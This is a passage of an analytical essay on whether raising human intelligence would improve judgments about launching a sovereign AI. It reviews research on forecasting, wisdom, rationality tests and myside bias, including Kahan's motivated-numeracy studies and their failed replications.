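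Enhancement would help only if intelligence itself makes people more accurate. Intelligence and accuracy could be correlated for other reasons, for example if intelligent people enjoyed forecasting more and put more work into it.

In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, tried to test whether higher IQ makes people's expectations more accurate or is only correlated with accuracy. He took a survey in which people over 50 in England estimated their chances of living to certain ages, and compared their answers with official life tables. An earlier version, *Born to be Biased*, reports that people with high IQs made substantially smaller errors and gave less noisy answers. He found the same when he used genetic variants linked to IQ in place of IQ itself. Parents pass on these variants more or less at random, so comparing people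 who carry different ones is a little like running an experiment.

Comparing people by genetic variants linked to intelligence is only a little like running a randomized experiment. The variants might also affect people's forecasts by some other route, such as longer schooling, and parents who carry them may bring up their children differently. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, Dawson says only that lower ability "may causally contribute" to biased estimates.

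His study is more useful here than the tournament in one way. People cannot practise predicting their own deaths, so the more intelligent ones did better without feedback on earlier attempts. However, they lived in a society with excellent statistics on when people die, and no such statistics exist for superintelligence.

Intelligence is also related to decision-making competence, according to two studies cited by Mellers and colleagues. Psychologists measure this competence with tasks such as applying a rule for choosing between products or giving consistent answers when a problem is worded differently. The psychologists know the correct answers in advance. A high score therefore shows that a person can reason well about a problem someone else has set out clearly, but the people deciding about a sovereign AI would have to set out the problem themselves.

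### Beyond the observed range

The people in these studies have ordinary or moderately exceptional ability. To learn about rarer ability, psychologists have followed gifted children into adulthood. The best-known project is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971. It selected children mostly by their scores on university entrance tests taken at about age 12 or 13. Even among children in the top one per cent, those with higher scores later earned more doctorates, published more research and obtained more patents.

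This is good evidence that more intelligence remains useful at a level where one might have expected it to stop mattering, and it supports the hope that enhanced people would solve more problems. But a patent shows that someone invented something new, not that they knew which of their ideas would fail, and still less that they were right to launch the invention. The study measures achievement, so it does not test Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, which is about self-correction.

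Its most select group also scored well below the level they have in mind. That group scored at about the level of one child in 10,000, an IQ of about 156, while Benson-Tilsen's target is seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205.

A rough calculation shows how little we can learn about such a person from the forecasting data. In the tournament, each additional standard deviation of ability was associated with about 0.22 standard deviations more accuracy. If that relationship were causal and held at every higher level of ability, seven more standard deviations of ability would add about 1.5 standard deviations of accuracy. The hundred forecasters who did best on the early questions beat the hundred who did worst by about 1.9 standard deviations on the later ones. The gain would therefore be large, but smaller than this gap among educated volunteers.

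There is no strong reason to expect accuracy to rise linearly with intelligence, though. It might level off because some events are unpredictable for anyone, or people of extraordinary ability might reason in ways that nobody in the tournament could. Benson-Tilsen counts this uncertainty among the risks of his own proposal. He writes that nobody understands the extremes of cognitive performance, so enhanced people might share some strong tendency that no one had foreseen.

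## How closely wisdom follows intelligence

Unlike the tournament forecasters, people deciding about a sovereign AI would also face questions that no later event could settle, such as whose interests count. For about thirty years, psychologists who study wisdom have tried to measure how well people think about such problems, where interests conflict and there is no agreed solution. Some have also given participants intelligence tests, which provide evidence on whether more intelligent people think better about these problems.

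### How psychologists measure wisdom

The oldest widely used test comes from a group led by Paul Baltes at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, who thought of wisdom as expertise in the conduct of life. An interviewer describes a difficult situation, for instance that a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and asks what one could consider and do. The participant thinks aloud. Trained raters then score the answer on five criteria, usually from 1 to 7, and average the results. They look for:

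- factual knowledge about people and the usual course of their lives
- practical knowledge, such as how to give advice
- attention to context, including a person's age, culture and period of history
- tolerance of other people's values
- recognition of how much is uncertain, and ideas for coping with it

Raters judge the thinking in an answer rather than the advice. Someone who says that a 15-year-old girl is far too young to marry and that her parents must forbid it will score badly. Someone who agrees that such marriages are usually a mistake, but asks whether the girl is gravely ill or lives where most girls marry at that age, will do better. Untrained raters who rely on their own idea of wisdom give fairly similar scores, according to *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023).

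Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, measures what he calls wise reasoning. Participants read about a conflict between social groups or between people who know each other, then say how they expect it to unfold and why. Raters check whether participants consider other people's perspectives, allow for change, look for compromise and admit the limits of their knowledge.

*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) illustrates the idea with a letter to an advice columnist from someone whose husband insists on showing political news clips to visiting friends. The writer wants to make him stop. A wise reasoner might notice that the letter contains little about his motives, that the habit may fade after the election, and that the friends have interests of their own. An intelligent but self-centred person might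 instead collect evidence against the husband (an example of myside bias) and make the quarrel worse.

Other psychologists ask people about themselves. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, for example, includes the statement "ignorance is bliss", and people who disagree with it score higher. Such questionnaires are cheap to run, but wise people may mark themselves down because they know their own faults, while foolish people may not notice theirs. Scores on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale also correlate at 0.27 with the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale seems to avoid that problem. People taking it recall one recent conflict in detail and then answer 21 questions about how they thought at the time.

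Robert Sternberg's 1998 balance theory has influenced definitions of wisdom more than tests of it. In his view, wise people apply their intelligence, creativity and knowledge to a common good. They balance their own interests against those of other people and larger institutions, in the short and long term. A committee of healthy young people who chose a launch date that suited people like themselves would be unwise by this standard, however well they judged the evidence.

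In 2019 a task force of wisdom researchers agreed on a model of wisdom much like Sternberg's. In this model, a wise person considers and balances several viewpoints, reflects, adapts solutions to the situation and knows the limits of their knowledge. They also have moral aims, such as pursuing the truth and weighing their interests fairly against other people's.

Wisdom tests have not converged in the same way. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier report that scores on different tests usually correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4, and Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, put the usual maximum at 0.3. A person who scores high on one test may therefore get an ordinary score on another. Glück and Weststrate add that there is no outside standard for who is wise, so it is hard to tell which test is best.

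### The correlation with intelligence

Dong and colleagues combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence, from 17 groups of participants in 16 articles and unpublished projects. The average correlation was 0.115, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.17. Differences in intelligence would account for a little over 1 per cent of the differences in wisdom scores. Journals' preference for striking results is unlikely to have distorted this figure, because about 41 per cent of the correlations came from unpublished work, and their average was the same as that of the published ones.

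The average conceals large differences between the tests:

| How the researchers measured wisdom | Correlation with intelligence | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.12 | yes |
| Raters scored people's answers | 0.15 | yes |
| People described themselves | 0.03 | no |
| Berlin tasks | 0.22 | yes |
| Grossmann's tasks | 0.05 | no |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | −0.10 | no |

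The Berlin tasks were the only wisdom test with a clear link to intelligence. Even on those tasks, openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity about new ideas, correlated with wisdom about as strongly as intelligence did (0.21). Across all the wisdom tests, openness had a correlation of 0.29, more than twice that of intelligence.

Individual studies disagree. In *How to measure wisdom*, the correlation between wisdom and a test of inductive reasoning ranged from −0.15 on one questionnaire to 0.22 on another, and was 0.10 for the Berlin tasks. Demetriou, Liakos and Kizilyürek (2021), in *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development*, give about 0.3 as the typical correlation between the processes that intelligence researchers study and those that wisdom researchers study, which is higher than the average for any wisdom test in the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis's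 lower figures deserve more weight because Dong and colleagues searched for studies systematically and included unpublished ones.

The correlation also depends on the type of intelligence measured. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and vocabulary they have built up. Wisdom had a correlation of 0.21 with crystallized intelligence but only 0.07 with fluid intelligence. This weakens the case for making people wiser by enhancing their brains, because an enhanced brain would presumably start with more fluid intelligence and would still have to acquire the knowledge.

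Demetriou and colleagues describe how that might happen. People with good fluid reasoning and the right interests build up broad knowledge. Some of them extend it to the big questions of human life, and a few of those learn enough from their own and other people's troubles to become wise. If this is right, enhancement could have a larger effect on wisdom than we would predict from the figure for fluid intelligence, but only after decades of experience and in people with suitable personalities.

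The link with crystallized intelligence could also be partly a result of the tests used. Two of the five Berlin criteria measure knowledge, and some of the tests that Dong and colleagues counted as crystallized were questionnaires about practical knowledge, so the two kinds of test partly measure the same thing. People with large vocabularies may also just sound wiser. Because Dong and colleagues examined one influence at a time, their results can't show whether knowledge is important for wisdom generally or whether researchers who used the Berlin tasks happened to use more vocabulary tests.

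### Why the true link may be stronger, or beside the point

As in the forecasting study, random error makes the correlation look smaller than it is. Grossmann and Brienza report that a person's wise reasoning varies from day to day at least as much as average wise reasoning varies between people. So a test on a single day is a poor guide to how wise someone generally is. If lasting differences between people accounted for only half of the variation in Berlin scores, the measured correlation of 0.22 would imply a true correlation of about 0.32.

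The definitions of wisdom also limit how strongly it can correlate with intelligence. Psychologists who include compassion, humility and moral aims in wisdom have no particular reason to expect intelligent people to score highly on them. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted a small correlation. The result is still relevant to the deployment decision, which calls for some of the same qualities, but it doesn't show that intelligence helps little with the rest of the decision.

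A more serious limitation is that none of these tests measures whether people turn out to be right. Glück and Weststrate argue that an action counts as wise because of how the person went about it, even if it ends badly. That is a sensible definition, but it means a committee with excellent scores might still be unable to tell a safe design from an unsafe one. The most relevant Berlin criterion is recognising uncertainty, but Dong and colleagues analysed total scores, which don't show how closely that criterion follows intelligence.

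### Tests of rational thinking

Tests of rationality do have correct answers, and scores on them follow intelligence much more closely. The best-known set is the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published in 2016. It covers reasoning about probability and scientific evidence, resistance to tempting wrong answers, and several kinds of bias. Total scores correlated at about 0.7 with a short measure of cognitive ability, so ability accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores.

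Stanovich nevertheless considers rationality separate from intelligence. An intelligence test measures how well people solve the problems they are given. Outside the test, people have to notice problems for themselves, question their first answers, and know some logic and probability. Stanovich coined the term "dysrationalia" for failing to do this despite being intelligent.

A sceptic can reply that two ordinary IQ tests often correlate no more strongly than 0.7, and that the figure would be higher without random error. On this view, Stanovich and his colleagues have built something close to another intelligence test under a different name. To refute this, they would need to show that scores on their test predict good decisions among equally intelligent people.

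The sceptic's position is more encouraging for the enhancement proposal. If rationality is mostly intelligence, raising intelligence should improve most of rationality too. But if Stanovich is right, about half of the differences in rationality between people have other sources, and enhancement might leave some biases almost unchanged.

### What a gain of 45 IQ points would predict

Suppose enhancement raised an average person's IQ from 100 to 145, a gain of three standard deviations. The predicted gain in wisdom is this gain multiplied by the correlation between intelligence and wisdom. The prediction is 0.9 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.3, but only 0.3 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.1.

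The table adds two other correlations. Its last column gives the chance that someone with an IQ of 145 scores below the general average on the quality being predicted, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation with intelligence | Predicted gain (standard deviations) | Average person rises from the 50th percentile to | Chance of scoring below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (close to the average for all wisdom tests) | 0.3 | 62nd | 38% |
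| 0.22 (Berlin tasks) | 0.66 | 75th | 25% |
| 0.3 (the figure from Demetriou and colleagues) | 0.9 | 82nd | 17% |
| 0.7 (Stanovich's rationality tests) | 2.1 | 98th | 0.2% |

With the lowest correlation, more than a third of people with an IQ of 145 would be less wise than the average person, but almost none would be less rational. A committee chosen only by IQ could therefore be excellent at reasoning about probabilities but only slightly better than a jury at handling a conflict of interests.

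As with forecasting, these predictions apply to enhancement only if intelligence itself causes the improvement. People who have an IQ of 145 today often had unusual parents, schools and interests, and they may owe some of their wisdom to those. Raising someone else's IQ to 145 would not give them that background. Similarly, most people acquire a large vocabulary by reading, but a pupil who memorises a dictionary will learn the words without having read the books.

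Enhancement could also increase wisdom more than the correlation would lead us to expect. Intelligent people tend to get more education and earn more. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, Brienza and Grossmann (2017) found that people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about their personal conflicts. They surveyed 2,145 Americans online and tested another 299 adults in person, and the result held when they accounted for fluid and crystallized intelligence. If higher social class makes people less wise, greater intelligence might increase wisdom more in someone whose class stayed the same.

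But enhancement would very likely change people's social position. Brienza and Grossmann also found that people reasoned less wisely in conflicts where they had more status than the other person. Enhanced people might have more status whenever they dealt with the people they were deciding for. Somewhat reassuringly, the class difference appeared only in personal conflicts and not in conflicts between groups in society, which are closer to the deployment decision.

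Multiplying by the correlation also assumes that each additional IQ point adds the same amount of wisdom. Demetriou and colleagues cite the view that wise people are highly intelligent but many intelligent people are not wise. This would happen if wisdom required a minimum level of intelligence and depended on other qualities above that level. Raising someone's IQ from 85 to 115 might then make them considerably wiser, while raising it from 115 to 145 might make hardly any difference.

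In Glück and Weststrate's model, knowledge and reasoning lead to wise behaviour only in people who are also open to new ideas, concerned for others and able to control their emotions. Someone who reasons wisely in a laboratory may therefore act foolishly under stress, and deciding to start a superintelligence would involve extreme stress. As a crude illustration, suppose that wise behaviour equals reasoning multiplied by composure, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Doubling reasoning from 5 to 10 would raise wise behaviour from 40 to 80 in a person with a composure of 8, but only from 10 to 20 in a person with a composure of 2.

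If the correlation is between 0.1 and 0.3, the calculation predicts that a gain of seven standard deviations in intelligence would raise wisdom by 0.7 to 2.1 standard deviations. But this estimate goes as far beyond the data as the similar one for forecasting.

### More capable but not wiser

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen uses this gap as an objection to his own proposal, although he warns that he does not believe every argument he lists. The objection is that if wisdom is largely independent of IQ, raising IQ would produce people who are more capable but no wiser. Capable people already endanger humanity by pursuing technology unwisely, so on this argument raising IQ would increase the danger.

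He compares it to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult, which would be disastrous on its own but not so bad if the child also gained an adult's self-control.

The wisdom studies support a milder version of this comparison. The correlations are small but mostly positive, so the child would gain an adult's strength and slightly more self-control. The imbalance behind the objection would remain, since ability would rise by three standard deviations and wisdom by only 0.3 to 0.9. Whether this would be dangerous depends on what the enhanced people were free to do. During an enforced halt, other people could stop them from building a superintelligence on their own. That protection would end when society asked the enhanced people whether to lift the halt.

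Benson-Tilsen thinks that alignment research depends more than other AI research on traits that do not follow IQ closely. Alignment researchers have to keep many constraints in mind and look for flaws in their own ideas. They need patience, and they have to stay sane while thinking about strange and frightening things without experiments to correct them. They must expect things to go wrong, as security engineers do, and drop interesting questions that don't help solve the problem.

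These traits could limit the benefit of intelligence, just as the slowest part of a job limits how fast one can finish it. Suppose researchers spend half their time on a project solving technical problems and half patiently checking for mistakes. If enhanced researchers solved the problems ten times faster but checked no faster, they would finish the project only 1.8 times faster. They would also be tempted to save time by checking less.

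Benson-Tilsen gives no measurements for these traits. The nearest evidence is the correlation of 0.05 between intelligence and scores on Grossmann's tasks, which give credit for recognising the limits of one's knowledge. That fits what Benson-Tilsen says about humility, but admitting ignorance about a quarrel between friends is very different from finding an error in one's own proof.

He had already replied to the general objection in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, where he calls judgment and wisdom difficult cognitive tasks and sees no clear limit to how much better people could get at them. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he includes wisdom among the virtues that better brains would improve, but says it also depends on "mental and social software", presumably habits of thought and culture.

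The reply and the objection use "intelligence" in different senses. Benson-Tilsen's broad definition covers every ability to solve problems by thinking, including wisdom, good judgment and empathy. Enhancing all of these abilities would make people wiser by definition. But he concedes that developers can only raise what they can measure, which in practice means IQ. The objection is about raising IQ, and the modest correlations in the wisdom studies apply to that too.

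The evidence from rationality tests is much more favourable to his reply. Scores on these tests have a correlation of 0.7 with intelligence, which suggests that intelligent people are considerably better at drawing the right conclusion from evidence. Estimating the chance that a design is safe is partly this kind of task. Deciding how much risk to impose on other people, or how to divide the benefits between the old and the young, is more like the problems in the wisdom tests. Enhancement should therefore improve estimates of safety more than it improves decisions about how much safety to demand.

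The wisdom tests may also be too easy to show what great intelligence can do. Most adults could think of the important considerations in the case of the 15-year-old girl if they took the trouble, so they differ mainly in whether they do. The deployment decision would involve far more considerations than anyone can easily keep in mind, so extra ability might matter more there. This defence is reasonable but so far only a guess.

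A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that strategic competence, the skill of seeing which large choices matter and acting on them in time, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. As rough evidence, the commenter points out that millions of people probably have an IQ above 145, yet hardly any of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The conclusion follows only if the rest are wrong to stay away, and some of them may have considered the danger and judged it to be small. The commenter also doesn't compare them with people of average intelligence. If people with an IQ of 145 are far more likely to work on AI risk than people with an IQ of 100, then intelligence helps, even if the great majority of both groups do something else.

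Evidence from history and from comparing countries is also inconclusive. Glück and Weststrate point out that societies are more intelligent and better educated than ever but face an unprecedented range of problems, many of which people created themselves. Benson-Tilsen sees better health, less war and more generous welfare over the last few centuries, but thinks growing wealth may be the cause. Demetriou and colleagues discuss a claim that populations with higher average intelligence are better at resolving conflicts. They reply that successful countries may simply provide more schooling, which raises test scores, and that advanced nations, including Germany, have made fatally self-defeating decisions.

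Benson-Tilsen also answers that making people wiser is itself a hard problem, and so another reason to want more intelligence. Enhanced people might find better ways to teach wisdom, but somebody would have to give them that task before they became powerful. Demetriou and colleagues think the teaching could begin in childhood, because children already learn to take another person's perspective, notice that they may be mistaken and reconcile conflicting views. Genetically enhanced children would take some twenty years to grow up, which leaves time for such an education. However, Demetriou and colleagues offer only a theory of how it might work, without a trial showing that it does.

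## Why intelligence does not remove bias towards one's own side

Scores on rationality tests correlate strongly with intelligence, but myside bias hardly does. Myside bias is the tendency to seek, weigh and produce evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It matters for the deployment decision because the people who understand a sovereign AI best will probably have spent years building it.

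### Arguments for whichever side one is on

A more intelligent person can think of more arguments and find more flaws in a study, but these skills are as useful for defending a belief as for testing it. Suppose a brilliant engineer and a competent one each get a worrying test result for a design they want to be safe. The competent engineer may report the result because she can't explain it away, while the brilliant one may quickly see several ways the test could have been faulty. Whether the brilliant engineer looks equally hard for reasons to believe the result depends on her habits and on what she wants to be true, which IQ tests don't measure.

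In 1985, the psychologist David Perkins asked people for arguments about disputed questions and found signs that intelligence does not remove this bias. More intelligent people gave more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less strongly related to how many they gave against their own position.

Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich, who later helped to devise the rationality tests, ran a similar experiment with university students in 2003. One question was whether students should pay the full cost of their education, $12,000 a year, instead of about $3,500. The students had to write arguments for and against. They wrote more for their own side, and the size of the imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability.

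In 2007 Stanovich and Richard West tested for this bias by asking more than 1,400 university students how far they agreed with disputed factual claims, then comparing the answers of people on different sides. Smokers were less willing than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less willing to accept the health risks of alcohol. This work and a follow-up in 2008 found such differences on 15 claims, and none of the differences was smaller among the more able students.

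Like the forecasters, these students were all fairly able, which can make a correlation look weaker than it is. But this would not normally reduce a correlation to zero, and several of these correlations were zero.

### When people know they should be impartial

Intelligence does help people avoid bias in some experiments. For example, psychologists may ask people whether "cigarettes are good for the health" follows from the premises "all things that are smoked are good for the health" and "cigarettes are smoked". It does follow, although the conclusion is false. More intelligent people are better at setting aside what they know about cigarettes and judging only the logic.

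The instructions for such puzzles tell people to assume that the premises are true, however odd they seem. Toplak and Stanovich required their students to argue both sides, but didn't tell them to put their own opinions aside. Intelligence seems to help people suppress a belief once they know they should, but not to help them notice that they should.

In another experiment from 2008, Stanovich and West told some Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 per cent wanted the United States to ban it. They told others the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. Nobody saw both versions, so nothing prompted participants to ask whether they would judge a car from the other country the same way. The more intelligent half of the participants were just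 as biased as the rest.

Formal reviewers of a sovereign AI would presumably be told to be impartial, and greater intelligence should help them follow that instruction. But researchers form much of their opinion of a design over years of ordinary work, as they decide which anomalies to pursue and whose criticism to take seriously, and nobody reminds them to be impartial each time they make such a decision.

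### Seeing bias in other people

People could still guard against their bias if they knew they had it, but most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to participants and asked how prone they and the average person were to each. More able participants had a larger blind spot, yet they were generally no less biased when tested.

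*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with an ability test, because West and his colleagues had relied on self-reported university entrance scores. In the first experiment, 653 Canadians and Americans rated how biased they and the average respondent were on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave themselves 4.2 on average and other people 4.7. People who scored higher on the ability test tended to show a larger gap, with a correlation of 0.20 both in this experiment and in a second one with 404 people.

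The more able people in the second experiment were less prone to three of the six biases that Mandel and colleagues tested, but this did not explain why they had larger blind spots.

The correlation of 0.20 is small, and an earlier experiment by other researchers found no such link. Mandel and colleagues also suspect that the blind spot is partly a product of how psychologists ask the question. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias, then rate the average person and themselves. They can reasonably repeat what they just read when rating the average person, but they learn much less about themselves from the description. So these experiments don't establish that intelligence makes people blind to their own bias, but they give no sign that it helps people notice it.

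### Skin cream and gun laws

The law professor Dan Kahan has made the stronger claim that greater reasoning ability can make people more biased. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by giving 1,111 American adults a table of numbers to interpret. Some participants had to work out whether a skin cream made rashes better or worse, and others whether cities that banned concealed handguns were more likely to see crime rise or fall. The following figures are from a version of the gun problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

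| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

At a glance, gun control looks bad, because crime rose in 223 cities that had it and fell in only 75, while it rose in only 107 cities without it. But crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. Kahan and his colleagues swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the right answer. They also measured participants' numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

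Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, about 75 per cent got the skin cream version right, but only 57 per cent got the gun version right. In the gun version, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics than if it did not. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was 25 points.

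Kahan's explanation is that people think hard only when they have a reason to. A conservative who glances at the table and concludes that gun control raises crime is satisfied and stops. A liberal who gets the same first impression looks again, and if she is numerate she finds the mistake. Numerate people on both sides therefore check only the results they dislike.

On this theory, such behaviour makes sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion on guns or the climate has almost no effect on policy, but a citizen can lose friends and standing by holding an opinion their own side rejects.

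### Replications and prior beliefs

Kahan's result was statistically fragile. The crucial quantity was the 20-point difference between the two gaps, and its margin of error was 16 points.

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and four more topics, including health care and illegal immigration. Kahan had blamed earlier failures to replicate his result on small and unrepresentative samples, so the team used a nationally representative panel and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough.

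People were 9 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. More numerate people did better by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the bias was large among less numerate people and almost absent among more numerate ones, which is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, but the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

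Most other attempts to replicate Kahan's finding have also failed. Stagnaro and colleagues count one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results, among them *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, showed no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in reading tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, so there was no political bias for numeracy to increase.

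Surveys nevertheless show that more intelligent people sometimes disagree more. Researchers at Ohio State University followed 1,267 Americans between February and July 2020. Political differences over the coronavirus were larger among those with higher cognitive ability, according to PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability*. This could be bias, but more intelligent people may also follow the news more closely and learn more of what their own side is saying.

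In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a similar possibility about Kahan's experiment. Able people might rely more on their prior beliefs about the facts without caring more about their political identity. For example, a liberal who has read ten good studies in which gun laws reduced crime would be right to suspect a mistake and check the figures if an eleventh seemed to find the opposite. Able people who did this more often would look more biased even though they were treating the evidence sensibly.

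To separate the two explanations, Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants about their prior beliefs. Participants did 6 points better when the right answer fitted those beliefs, and 8 points better when it suited their politics. So political bias is real, and prior beliefs do not fully account for it. But numeracy changed neither effect, so the amplification of bias that both explanations were meant to explain did not appear.

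### The dispute in 2026

Two recent papers suggest that the effect of ability on bias is small on average and depends on the topic. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) collected almost 5,000 ratings of news messages from 504 people in Britain. The link between motivated reasoning and cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer, was probably small. On political topics, more reflective people were probably slightly less biased, though they may have been slightly more biased.

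In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave participants in Austria, Germany and Britain an actual IQ test, with abstract patterns to complete. Participants also took a news quiz, mostly on immigration, inequality, climate change and scientific controversies, and could earn money for correct answers. People with higher IQs were better at recognising both truths that conflicted with their views and truths that supported them. Overall, the gap between how well they recognised the two kinds was no smaller than it was for people with lower IQs.

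On science, though, more educated people were more biased. Participants then saw a further report on each question, which they knew had a three-in-four chance of being right. Those with higher IQs were also more inclined to discount unwelcome reports on science.

Cefala and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A right answer is worth 1 to a person if it fits their views and 1 − *v* if it does not, where *v* is the strength of their bias. A wrong answer is worth nothing. Suppose half of all claims are true. Someone who always gives the answer they like will be right half the time and earn 0.5 on average. Someone who investigates and has a chance *q* of being right will earn *q*(1 − *v*/2) on average, minus a penalty for the effort.

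Investigating is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is greater than 1/(2 − *v*), even if it takes no effort. People must expect to be right more than two-thirds of the time when *v* is 0.5, and more than about 91 per cent of the time when *v* is 0.9. Ability makes it easier to be accurate, so it should reduce bias as long as *v* stays the same. On scientific topics, however, the more educated participants also had stronger opinions.

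This is the most worrying result for the enhancement proposal, because alignment is a difficult scientific subject on which the best-informed people often have strong opinions. Cefala and colleagues suggest that deep expertise can also make people more motivated to reach conclusions that fit their identity, though they tested the general public rather than experts.

The dispute continues. At a 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), a group announced plans to replicate another experiment suggesting that elaborate reasoning increases bias (SIPS, *Motivated Reasoning*, 2025). On present evidence, Kahan's claim that ability generally makes people more biased is probably wrong. The older, more modest finding that ability does little to reduce the bias has held up much better.

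### Actively open-minded thinking

If intelligence does not make people fair to the other side, some other trait might. The main candidate is actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and to take other views seriously. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire that includes items such as "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with one's established beliefs". People who disagree with that item score higher.

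In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, open-mindedness had a correlation of only 0.37 with cognitive ability, which means that many intelligent people are not especially open-minded. Mandel and colleagues cite several studies in which more open-minded people made more accurate judgments and were less prone to some biases. The forecasting tournament also supports this indirectly, because forecasters who updated their predictions often tended to be more accurate, and open-minded people should be more willing to update.

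The direct evidence that open-mindedness reduces myside bias is weak, though. In Stanovich and West's 2007 experiments, thinking dispositions were barely better than intelligence at predicting the size of the bias. In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, more open-minded people were less prone to only one of the six biases, while more able people were less prone to three. The more open-minded people also had slightly larger blind spots. Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that open-mindedness had "perverse effects" on polarisation over climate change.

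The questionnaire may be part of the problem, because people can sincerely agree that one should consider contrary evidence and, like intelligent people, still not notice when they fail to do so. An observer could learn more from what someone has done, such as whether they have ever abandoned a project because of a critic's argument. Willingness to consider contrary evidence is still worth looking for in a judge, mainly because it seems to improve accuracy in general, but nobody has shown that it removes bias towards one's own side.

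### Would more intelligent AI researchers see the danger?

Benson-Tilsen relies on a more optimistic view of self-deception in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. An obvious objection to enhancement is that some enhanced people would work for AI companies. He replies that this might even be an improvement, since most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, and more intelligent ones would realise that they were building something lethal. He compares them to people who understand exponential growth well enough to be frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic.

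He accepts that very clever people can deceive themselves, especially when their salary depends on it. But he thinks self-deception is a matter of degree and gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. People easily dismiss something abstract that may happen in twenty years, but they rarely jump off a roof sincerely believing they can fly. Understanding can make an abstract danger concrete. Someone who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a needle that has just been in an infected person's arm, even though they can't see the virus.

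The experiments support part of this argument. In Stagnaro and colleagues' experiment and Cefala and colleagues' quiz, more able people were better at finding the right answer even when it was unwelcome. Kahan's theory also offers some support. People have little reason to correct false beliefs about the climate, because their own beliefs make no difference to what happens to them. An AI researcher who came to see the project as a threat to their own life would have a much stronger reason to get the answer right.

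But people recoil from a needle contaminated with HIV because doctors have seen what the virus does and nobody they know disputes it, whereas no one has seen a superintelligence kill anybody. Understanding such a system will make the danger vivid to a researcher only if they believe it would be lethal, and AI researchers disagree about that. Someone who believes a design is safe can use the same intelligence to imagine in detail how it would cure cancer.

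The students who drank heavily are a less encouraging comparison than the needle. Alcohol's harms are well established and would happen to the students themselves, yet they were less willing than others to acknowledge them, and the more able students were no less biased. A superintelligence would be far deadlier than alcohol, but it too offers benefits soon and a disputed chance of harm later.

Even if Benson-Tilsen is right about most researchers, those who recognised the danger might resign, leaving the companies with researchers who had not recognised it but might be just as intelligent. Data on whether the most capable AI researchers today are more worried than their colleagues would help, but Benson-Tilsen offers none.

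His other argument does not require researchers to overcome their bias. At present they can dismiss a warning by telling themselves that they are clever and the critics don't understand AI. This would be harder if many people who were plainly more intelligent and better informed all said the work was too dangerous. The need to keep their peers' respect, which Kahan blames for bias, would then push researchers towards caution. It would push them just as strongly towards a launch if most of the enhanced people wanted one.

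### Judges with a stake in the launch

A bias in favour of launching would make the judges in the earlier worked example much less reliable. In that example, waiting was worth 0.9 and *d* measured each judge's discrimination. Now suppose each judge hopes for a launch and so adds one point to every score without noticing.

| Judge | Approved designs that are safe, no bias | Approved designs that are safe, with bias | Unsafe designs approved per 1,000 proposals, with bias |
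|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 1 | 92% | 82% | 1 |
| *d* = 2 | 95% | 80% | 29 |
| *d* = 3 | 98% | 83% | 36 |

With the bias, all three judges fall below 90 per cent, so humanity would do better to wait than to follow any of them. Being better at telling safe designs from unsafe ones hardly helps. The best judge also approves more unsafe designs than the other two do. It approves 36, but would approve only 3 without the bias.

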